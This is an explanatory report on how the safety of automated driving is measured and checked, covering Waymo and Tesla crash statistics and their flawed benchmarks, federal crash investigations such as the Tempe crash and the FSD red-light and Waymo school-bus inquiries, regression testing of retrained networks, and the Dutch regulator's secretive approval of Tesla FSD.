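The time of day could bias the comparison the other way. Human crash rates are highest at night and on weekends, peaking between midnight and 4 a.m., according to *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study. Waymo's main benchmark uses annual averages. If its taxis do proportionally more late-night driving than humans do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

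The IIHS study partly addresses the concern about a company evaluating itself, because outside researchers assessed the crashes using their own method. They still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage figures.

### What this says about learned driving

Waymo's record is the best available for any automated driving system, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that learned driving works. Waymo trains its model end to end but adds a separate safety check, and it has not published how often the check steps in or how the balance between learned and programmed parts has changed over the years.

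The safety page also pools every driverless mile to date. More than four-fifths of those miles came after 2024, so the totals mostly reflect recent software, though not any single version. They can't be applied to a company whose network drives with fewer checks, or to roads that Waymo doesn't use. None of its five areas gets much snow, for example.

### Tesla's numbers

Tesla's safety claims concern FSD (Supervised), which is a driver-assistance system. In July 2025 its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the claim at a shareholder meeting that November, where Elon Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes", according to Electrek. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla used slides to tell regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands that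 cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. This nearly matches Musk's chart, since 85 percent fewer crashes means 6.7 times the distance between them.

Tesla argues that its cars record their own crashes across a very large fleet, that the resulting crash rate is far below the national one, and that slow regulators are therefore holding back a technology that saves lives. Automatic recording is an advantage because it doesn't depend on a driver deciding to call the police. Tesla also warns owners that they must supervise the system, and the company acknowledges in its safety report that poor reception or damaged equipment can prevent a car from sending its data.

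Reuters examined the figures in an investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished in May. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal then raised the objections in a June 16 letter to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026).

Their main objection is that Tesla compared crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Many cars are towed after crashes in which no airbag deployed. Electrek says the mismatch inflates Tesla's safety claim by a factor of three, which would reduce "ten times safer" to a little over three times. The senators point out that federal data on airbag crashes was available.

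The senators also object that Tesla compared its cars with all vehicles on US roads, which are much older on average and lack many modern safety features. The evidence they discuss includes no comparison for Tesla like the Swiss Re one for Waymo.

Crash counts also depend on how they treat late takeovers. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. At 45 mph, a car covers about 100 m in five seconds and 600 m in 30. If a driver sees the car heading for a red light and takes over seven seconds before a collision, Tesla's count excludes the crash. But the longer window includes some crashes that drivers caused themselves after switching the system off. Publishing both counts would show how much the choice of window changes the total.

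The senators also worry about crashes violent enough to destroy the equipment that reports them. The worst crashes would then be the most likely to be missing from the data.

Reuters also spoke to former Tesla employees who labeled video from the cars, and seven of them said they would not trust FSD to drive them. They had watched it fail repeatedly. Their accounts are good evidence that the failures happen, but people who watch clips of failures can't tell how many miles the cars drive without one.

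### How to look 4.5 times safer without improving

This example uses invented counts, all per 100 million miles. A company sells new cars with a driving system that makes them neither more nor less likely to crash than other new cars.

| Comparison | Company's count | Benchmark | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes, new cars only | 45 | 45 | None |
| Airbag crashes, with a benchmark of cars of all ages | 45 | 60 | 1.3 times safer |
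| The company's airbag crashes against tow-away crashes in cars of all ages | 45 | 180 | 4 times safer |
| The same, leaving out 5 crashes in which the driver took over early | 40 | 180 | 4.5 times safer |

Every count in the table could be accurate. The advantage comes entirely from changing what the two columns measure, mostly from the switch to tow-away crashes.

Counting tow-away crashes can also make a fleet look worse than it is. Jang found 791 crashes in which tow trucks removed only the automated car and 159 in which they removed the other vehicle, even though the automated car was more often stationary. Operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, sometimes because of a damaged sensor.

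Even a perfect comparison would not show how well FSD drives alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every 50,000 miles the system makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and that the human driver catches 99 of every 100 such mistakes. Together they would crash once every 5 million miles. Without the driver, the software would crash a hundred times as often. To separate the software's performance from the driver's, outsiders need to know how often drivers step in and what would have happened if they hadn't. Developers can estimate what would have happened by replaying the moment in a simulator, but that estimate is open to the same doubts as any other simulation.

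### Honking in place of crashes

Tesla produced a separate study for Europe and shared it with regulators in April 2026 while seeking approval for FSD. Reuters asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine it, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports their findings. The study compared cars using FSD with manually driven Teslas in Europe. This was a much closer match than in the American figures, which compared Teslas with an old national fleet.

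But the cars using FSD had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles. At the human rate in the IIHS study, drivers would average 0.8 police-reported crashes per 200,000 miles, so a careful driver and a mediocre one could both easily have none over that distance. By the rule of three, a crash-free record over 200,000 miles rules out only rates above 15 crashes per million miles, nearly four times the human rate.

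Tesla therefore used what it called "surrogates" for crashes: honking, infrequent use of turn signals, rapid acceleration and braking, automatic emergency braking, and hard cornering. Researchers often use such measures when crashes are too rare to count. The measures are useful only if they correlate with crashes, and the researchers told Reuters that this is doubtful for honking and turn signals. Hard braking is a better measure, though its relation to crash rates isn't well established either.

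A measure that works for people may also fail for a network. Someone who brakes hard all the time is probably following too closely or not paying attention. But a car whose network fails to detect a red light doesn't brake for it. The car could drive through the intersection at a steady speed, with no honking and no hard cornering, and do well on all of Tesla's measures.

Tesla's professional engineering drivers supervised the cars using FSD, while ordinary owners drove the others, so any difference could come from the software or from the person supervising it. All seven researchers said the study provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

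### The data outsiders need

Waymo shows what a company can publish. Anyone can download its driverless miles by city and by small map area, the human benchmark figures, and a list of crashes that gives the severity of each one and links it to its federal report. The main thing missing is mileage by software version.

According to IIHS, no other company in the IIHS study publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't work out those companies' crash rates. NHTSA requires crash reports but not mileage. Tesla publishes its conclusions, but the senators had to ask NHTSA whether the agency had ever requested the data, definitions and methods behind them.

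Jang used a language model to sort the federal reports by crash type, then compared driverless cars' mix of crashes with human drivers', which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes that involved a turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share that involved a single vehicle was also smaller. In rear-end crashes, the driverless car was usually the one in front. The model identified about 74 percent of crash types correctly where Jang could check them, but the findings held up under several definitions of a reportable crash. A bigger limit is that the method can't show how often cars crash, because a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

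In their letter, the senators ask NHTSA to require the missing figures: miles driven, number of vehicles, crash severity, road type, operating conditions, and the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They also want reports of events without a crash, including traffic violations, sudden stops, and cars blocking emergency crews. Running a red light on an empty street would then be counted. NHTSA has described its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a basis for ranking companies. That description is fair, but it leaves nobody responsible for checking the rankings that companies publish themselves.

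The International Transport Forum similarly recommends that governments everywhere require reports of safety incidents, including any time the system disengages during testing, along with how far and in what environments the cars drove. It suggests that data on near misses may be useful too. The Forum also wants authorities to examine how risk shifts between groups of people, which an overall rate can hide. By Waymo's figures, injury crashes involving pedestrians are down 93 percent, but rear-end injury crashes are down only 48 percent.

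Teoh and colleagues also ask for mileage by month and location, with supervised and driverless driving kept apart, one record per crash, and the same injury scale that police use. They read hundreds of narratives by hand to cover 50 million miles, a laborious process they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

Neither the senators nor the Forum asks for mileage by software version. That figure matters more for learned driving than for almost any other kind of product, because retraining can change how the car behaves everywhere. Suppose Waymo drives 4 million miles a week and replaces its software every six weeks. Each version then covers 24 million miles and, at the current rate, has about 16 injury crashes. That is enough to show that the version is far safer than the human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles. But the interval around the version's own rate runs from about 0.4 to 1.1 per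 million miles, so a version 50 percent worse than the one before could be replaced before anyone could tell from its crashes that it was worse.

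## Investigating a failure and checking the repair

Crash rates can show that a fleet has a problem, but finding the cause requires examining a single event in detail. The best-known such investigation followed a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. A test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate carmakers, published its report in November 2019.

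### The design choices behind the Tempe crash

Uber's system was modular, so investigators could follow what each part did. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The perception software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was moving into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and in any case Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

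With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. The engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms. At the impact speed of 39 mph, a car travels about 17 m in that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before it hit her. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving.

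Somebody at Uber had made each of these choices, and the company could reverse them. It removed the delay and ran the recorded sensor data through its revised software. In that simulation, the car recognized a pedestrian 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Investigators can examine those factors the same way whatever software a car runs, but not the one-second delay. A network can also learn to brake late, and there may be no line of code that causes it to, so investigators have to find the reason by experiment.

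### From a recording to a cause

Suppose a car with a learned policy stops at a red light, waits, and then drives on while the light is still red. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

Investigators first need to secure the recording and the exact software version. The recording should include the raw sensor data, the planned path, the commands sent to the brakes and steering, anything the driver did, and any messages to remote staff. The version covers the weights, the surrounding code, the map and the runtime guard. A developer can identify the weights file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. Investigators need to act quickly because an overnight update can replace the software that was running.

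This step establishes who was in control and what information the car had, and it can end the inquiry. After a Tesla killed a woman in her Texas home in June 2026, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the self-driving software was not to blame (Newsday, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

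If the software was in control, investigators can replay the event by feeding the recorded data to the same version of the software. If the network again plans to enter the intersection, the recorded data and this version are enough to produce the mistake, but investigators still don't know which part of the data matters. If the mistake doesn't recur, the recording may be missing something, such as the network's memory of earlier images, or the fault may be in the timing or the hardware.

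Next, investigators vary one factor at a time. In the example, the turn lane beside the self-driving car had a green arrow, and the car in that lane had started to move. The investigators edit the recording and run each version 20 times, with tiny differences in timing and image noise.

| Change to the recording | Runs in which the car enters on red |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 |
| Turn arrow changed from green to red | 1 of 20 |
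| Car in the turn lane erased | 19 of 20 |
| Equally large patch of sky altered | 20 of 20 |

The arrow triggered the mistake in this scene. Investigators altered the sky to check that the network wasn't reacting to just any edit. They can then add a green arrow to recordings in which the car waited correctly. If the car now drives off, they have much better evidence that the arrow triggers the mistake in general.

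Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause when there are two. If the network would proceed in response to either the arrow or the moving car, changing only one of them makes no difference, so neither appears to be a cause. Investigators therefore also have to test combinations. Five suspected factors, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, which is manageable in a simulator.

They then search the fleet's records for similar events. The search should cover all waits at a red light beside a green arrow, including those when the car behaved well, and not only complaints. Suppose it finds 40,000 such waits and the car drove off in 12 of them, or 0.03 percent, with an approximate 95 percent interval from 0.017 to 0.053 percent. If the car drove off only 6 times in 2 million waits without a green arrow, the mistake is about 100 times as common with the arrow. This evidence from real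 traffic supports the replay result, and a regulator can use the rate to judge how urgent the repair is. For a supervised car, the count should include the times when the driver braked first.

None of this explains why the network learned to follow the arrow. Perhaps the arrow and the main light turned green together in most of its training recordings. The developer can test that by removing or rebalancing those recordings, retraining the network several times from different random starting weights, and checking whether the mistake disappears. This is the closest equivalent to finding Uber's one-second delay. The test is expensive, and nobody can run it without the training data.

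Developers sometimes put a simulated human driver into the replay instead. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Education Week (2026), Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph and that, by its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison is useful, but it puts the human driver in "this same situation". A careful driver might have approached more slowly after seeing children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars. NHTSA's investigation covers how the car is meant to behave in school zones, so it can also examine how fast the car approached.

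### The inquiry into FSD and red lights

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry, PE25012, into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.88 million cars and lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Owners' complaints account for 44 of the reports, and NHTSA published their reference numbers in *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025), so anyone can look them up.

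Running red lights and entering the opposing lane stand out among the reported violations. In six cases, a car using FSD entered an intersection on red and collided with other vehicles, causing injuries in four. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely before driving on. The 58 reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people don't report every violation and the document gives no mileage.

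Several of the incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which NHTSA took as a sign that the problem might be repeatable. That helps investigators, because anyone with a Tesla can return to the intersection and try to reproduce the failure. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since "taken action to address the issue at this intersection", but did not describe the action. If Tesla only corrected its map of that intersection, others with a similar layout would be no safer, whereas retraining the network could have changed the cars' behavior at every intersection in the country.

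Because FSD is a driver-assistance system, NHTSA is also asking whether drivers had enough warning and time to step in. Drivers have very little warning or time when a car waiting at a red light suddenly starts moving.

By December 3 the counts had risen to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports. They appear in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter with eleven numbered questions that gives a good idea of what a regulator now wants to know about such a system. NHTSA asked for:

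- miles driven each month, with FSD on and off
- the software, FSD and map versions in use at each incident
- for each crash, a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with what the system perceived, whether that was accurate or conflicted with the map, what it planned, what it showed the driver, and what the driver did
- Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have prevented the outcome
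- every relevant test, simulation and study, including planned ones
- every relevant change to the system, the reason for it, evidence of its effect, and whether Tesla intended to file a recall

Together these cover most of what an investigator needs for the steps above. The timeline shows whether the car failed to detect the red light or detected it and went anyway. In an end-to-end system, though, a logged "signal: red" may have had no influence on the planned path, so the log alone can't establish why the car went. NHTSA asked about simulations but did not explicitly request the weights or the training data in any of the eleven questions, so it could not run its own replays with what it asked Tesla to send.

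Refusing to answer can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In January 2026 Tesla asked for more time to answer most of the questions, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gives Tesla's reasons. A keyword search had returned many irrelevant records, and 8,313 records still needed review by hand, at about 300 a day. After that, Tesla expected to analyze only about 10 confirmed incidents a week. NHTSA moved the deadline from January 19 to February 23, and Tesla had already said it would probably need a second extension.

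At that pace, 200 incidents would take 20 weeks, and the software keeps changing in the meantime. Tesla released an FSD update the same week the inquiry became public, according to Carrier Management. Investigators can therefore spend months explaining a version that few cars still run. PE25012 was still open in March 2026, one of three federal investigations of FSD under way at the time, according to Electrek.

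### Three videos from a member of the public

Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect, so the first evidence can come from outside the agency. On September 23, 2026, it received a petition, with links to three videos, claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. On October 9, the agency opened a review covering about 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

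In this review, NHTSA decides only whether to grant the petition, and granting it would start an investigation. By law the agency has 120 days, until late January 2027, though it often takes longer. The records list four incidents and no crashes.

Three videos are enough to establish speeding in a school zone if they show the car's speed, the sign, and that the school limit was in force at that hour. They can't show how often it happens, because people don't post videos of robotaxis obeying the limit. They also can't show whether the car missed the sign, misjudged the time of day or was keeping up with traffic. Answering those questions requires Tesla's logs. Driver attention isn't a factor, because Tesla's cars in this case are automated driving systems.

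### The crash-reporting order and its black bars

NHTSA gets much of its information through Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance. The company must file a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, and must do so within five days for the most serious crashes. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened, January 23, and filed the required report on January 28, according to the NHTSA (2026) document that opened the investigation.

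The order works less well when a company learns of a crash late or can't find it in its own data. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a fatal crash in poor visibility on November 28, 2023, involving a Tesla using FSD. Tesla reported the crash seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the system that detects poor visibility. The five-day deadline starts when a company learns of a crash, so a long gap isn't necessarily a violation. But Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

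NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can request confidentiality for the three fields an outside investigator would read first: the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was within its operational design domain.

Two fatal crashes show the effect. In October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live lane of a Florida freeway, and another did the same in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both drivers died. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's federal reports, which confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but Tesla had blacked out all three fields. The public versions of the reports are therefore consistent with several causes, each of which would need a different remedy. The software might have braked for something that wasn't there, or stopped because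 the driver no longer responded to warnings, as such systems are designed to do. The driver might have pressed the brake, or the car might have broken down.

In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths with redacted records. As the headline suggests, outsiders may not be able to tell which of Tesla's two systems was driving. This matters because a crash involving older Autopilot software provides little evidence about FSD's learned policy. Redaction also prevents outsiders from grouping crashes by software version to see whether an update made things worse. By contrast, the insurance researchers who judged Waymo's crashes one by one had narratives to read.

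### Why each repair needs new evidence

After the Tempe crash, Uber could delete a delay from its software and know roughly what else would change. Engineers who retrain a network can't know this in advance. After training on 5,000 more examples of red lights beside green arrows, a car might wait at red lights but also hesitate at green ones.

Engineers look for such side effects with regression tests, in which they run the old and new versions on the same cases. (A regression is something that used to work and no longer does.) The total number of failures can fall even when a repair introduces many new ones. Suppose the old version fails 40 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 30. If the new version fixed 35 of the old failures, then 25 of its 30 failures are new. If most of those involve cyclists, the developer has replaced one danger with another. A regulator should therefore ask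 for the list of cases whose result changed, not just the two totals.

To catch overfitting, the set must also include cases that the developer didn't use in the repair. In the green-arrow example, these would be different intersections, signal designs and times of day.

A developer can also run the new version silently in customers' cars while the old one drives, and record where their plans differ. This covers far more situations than a test set, but it is still an open-loop test. Finally, the developer can install the update in a few cars and watch for trouble before installing it in more.

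A repair may cover only part of the problem. In its inquiry into crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA reported that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it at the time. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In March 2026 the agency moved the inquiry to the next stage, an engineering analysis. The opening document (NHTSA, 2026) adds six more incidents to examine, and the agency wants to establish which cars can take the update and what the update can detect.

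Waymo recalled its cars twice in 2026 for similar failures. The June recall came after several cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The second recall suggests that the first repair had not made the cars avoid closed roads in general. It doesn't prove that the first repair failed, since the causes may differ.

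### Update rules, and which old miles still count

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates in countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing updates. They must record which software each vehicle has, check before release whether an update affects anything the authority approved, test the update, inform owners, and make sure that a failed installation leaves the car safe. If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. Software that matters for an approval can carry an identification number that inspectors read from the car.

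The records are the most valuable part of the regulation for an investigator because they link an event to a software version. But the regulation mostly governs the manufacturer's process and doesn't set how much driving evidence a new version needs. Its central question is whether an update affects an approved function, and the developer of a retrained end-to-end system can rarely be confident that it doesn't. The United States has no comparable approval step. A company can release an update when it likes, but must report a recall if the update repairs a safety defect.

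Only some of the evidence from earlier driving still applies after engineers retrain the network. Evidence about the brakes and sensors does, and so does some of the evidence about a runtime guard, if the guard is unchanged and engineers test it again with the new network. Evidence about driving behavior is the least likely to still apply.

One way to handle this is to count each mile driven by the old version as a fraction of a mile driven by the new one. Suppose the old version drove 20 million miles without a certain kind of crash and the new one has driven 2 million, also without one. The rule of three then gives these upper limits on the rate of that kind of crash.

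| Weight of each old mile | Miles counted | Upper limit per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 million | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 7 million | 0.43 |
| 1 | 22 million | 0.14 |

The choice of weight changes the answer elevenfold, so the developer should choose it before seeing the results and give a reason. The developer can defend a high weight for the overall crash rate if each of its last ten versions had nearly the same rate as the one before. The weight should be zero for any behavior that the update was meant to change or that differs noticeably between versions in the regression tests.

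### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, as in the rest of the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until it has finished picking up or dropping off children. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature was meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car moved off.

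This is a textbook regression, since the older feature caused no such trouble until the predictions feeding it changed. Millions of miles driven with the feature before that change would have given no warning. Waymo doesn't specify in the filing which of these parts were learned and which were programmed. Its system is a hybrid, so the case can't be counted as a failure of purely end-to-end driving. According to the website Intelligibberish (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says that Waymo has recently moved toward end-to-end learning and that its older miles may not predict how the newer software behaves.

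Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on September 22. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a repair across the fleet between November 5 and 17. On December 10 it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. By its count, the fault had led to 12 citations and no collisions.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17 because of media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Austin school district kept its own count using cameras on its buses. A letter from Austin ISD listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had written on November 5 that updates were in place, though some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the update. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that an NHTSA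 official was still asking Waymo by email on November 24 whether a fix existed, a week after the company finished installing the update.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off, but Waymo declined. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quotes the company's reply to a local television station, in which it cited 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't address the district's concern, because a low overall crash rate is compatible with a specific fault that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

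Violations continued after the repair, and by mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more in roughly five school weeks, excluding holidays. The earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight on average, but even at that rate there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing five or fewer. The district's count therefore can't establish whether the repair reduced violations.

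At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software had stopped the car correctly, so retraining its yielding behavior would not have prevented the violation. Better instructions for remote staff might have prevented it, as might a rule that the car must remain stopped while its sensors detect an extended stop arm.

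An assistant police chief for the district said that about 98 percent of drivers cited that semester for illegally passing a school bus didn't get a second citation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because its cars share one driving system and together probably meet far more buses than any one person does. Violations per stopped bus would be a fairer way to compare them.

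On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That could be true even if the repair had cut the rate sharply, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks and the period since then is much longer. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

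The later incidents could have come from the original fault, a new fault introduced by a later software version, or mistakes by remote staff. To tell these causes apart, NHTSA needs the software version in each car, the messages between the car and remote assistants, and the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered under each version.

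## Deciding what the public may see

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, examined Tesla's FSD (Supervised) for more than 18 months before approving it on April 10, 2026. It tested how the system behaves, which is the right approach for a network that nobody can read, but it has released almost none of the results. RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said that month, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively," according to Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026).

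### One country's approval

EU rules allowed hands-free driver assistance only on highways, so FSD could not get an ordinary approval for city streets. Tesla applied instead under Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's main law on approving vehicles. The article lets an authority exempt a new technology from rules it doesn't fit, if the manufacturer shows with test results that the vehicle is at least as safe as the rules require. BMW and Ford received such exemptions in 2024, before Tesla did, according to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Mobiliteitsbeleid* (2026), a letter from the Dutch transport minister to parliament.

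The approval is provisional and at first covered only the Netherlands. Other EU countries can recognize it for their own roads or wait for a vote of all 27 member states. Four days after the Dutch decision, a Tesla policy manager was lobbying the Swedish authorities to approve FSD, before regulators there had reviewed any documentation.

Nearly a dozen countries have now allowed the system, and their regulators rely heavily on the Dutch research, Claims Journal reported in October. Denmark recognized the approval in June. The Danish motoring association FDM had assessed the system itself and said it found a serious error in the system's behavior, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026), a road-safety group in Brussels. If RDW's tests missed something, drivers in all these countries are exposed to it.

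### What RDW has disclosed

RDW gave its fullest account in June, in RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It lists:

- more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including busy city traffic and extreme weather
- more than 1,000 test runs of its own
- data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with FSD
- a comparison with recent Teslas that did not have FSD
- a review of Tesla's statistical analysis by RDW's data experts

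These figures show how much work RDW did, but not how the car performed. RDW does not say how many runs the car failed, what it counted as a failure, or how many runs involved a red light. Most of the distance presumably came from Tesla's own test fleet, since a single car would have to average 600 km/h to cover 1.8 million km in 3,000 hours.

RDW's conclusion has also become weaker. In April, RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it wrote that FSD was "at least as safe as" those systems. The June claim would be true even if FSD were only as safe as the others. RDW based both claims on strict monitoring of the driver, so neither is about how well the network drives.

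The early road record raises a similar problem. RDW said that by mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km with FSD "without any relevant incidents". Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reports that Tesla mentioned three collisions, all on smaller roads, in a statement covering nearly the same period. Both accounts can be true if RDW did not consider the collisions relevant, but RDW has not explained what it means by "relevant".

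RDW continues to monitor the system. It temporarily requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and it can investigate further or impose measures on the company. The monthly reports go to RDW, not to the public.

### Tesla's requests and RDW's defense

Tesla pressed for secrecy from late 2024 onward, according to emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request and described in *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. In April 2025 a Tesla employee wanted confirmation that RDW would "never" release a particular document, and wrote that the company could not provide more information "until this matter is clarified". RDW answered that public-records law shouldn't be a problem, because manufacturers can always request an exemption.

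Tesla also wanted a lighter review. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarizes the correspondence. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical for our leadership", which would use that date to "measure the goodwill" of the regulator. The following April, Tesla objected to a €365,000 invoice for five months of work and refused to pay until it received an hour-by-hour account of every RDW employee's work on the project. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW might reduce its effort.

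Tesla argued that RDW should accept Tesla's own test reports without sending an inspector to witness the tests, and RDW offered to monitor some of the tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question the quality of the update process.

Five experts on automated vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW did not comment on the emails themselves, but said it "assesses driver assistance systems from all manufacturers objectively and independently" and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment. RDW also denies withholding information at Tesla's request and says it decides for itself how to protect trade secrets.

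Some of this is ordinary, since companies dispute invoices and an inspector can watch certain tests well enough by video. The reply about updates is more worrying, because how Tesla checks a retrained network before release is one of the main things an authority should examine. But the emails can't show whether the tests were lax. RDW could address much of the suspicion by publishing the test results.

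RDW could also clear up which of Tesla's data it used. It told Reuters that it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla, but in its own explanation it described using Tesla data after checking how the company collected it. The two statements probably refer to different data. RDW seems to have set aside Tesla's American safety statistics and used measurements from European test cars.

### A question in parliament

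On June 16, Habtamu de Hoop, an opposition member of the Dutch parliament, questioned the transport minister, Vincent Karremans, about the approval (transcript in Tweede Kamer, *Vragen De Hoop*). Karremans conceded that people could question Tesla's American figures, but said RDW had not used them. When De Hoop asked whether anyone had independently verified RDW's research, Karremans said yes, because RDW had done it independently. But RDW's independence from Tesla does not show that anyone else checked RDW's research.

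De Hoop then asked for whatever the minister could share without the business-sensitive parts. Karremans agreed to look at what was possible but would not commit. He said the data ran to billions of points, and he did not want to make the process political.

He is right that politicians should not decide whether a particular car passes, which is why countries give the job to an agency like RDW. But parliament would have read the results two months after the approval, so it would not have been making that decision. De Hoop had not asked for billions of data points, and a table of test situations, runs and failures would have fit on a few pages.

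### Other regulators and the critics

Regulators in six European countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, also told Reuters that concerns about trade secrets prevented them from releasing data on FSD's tests or performance. But the Norwegian road authority, which had seen the Dutch data, told drivers by email that Tesla's public statistics make the cars look safer than they do in the data regulators were reviewing.

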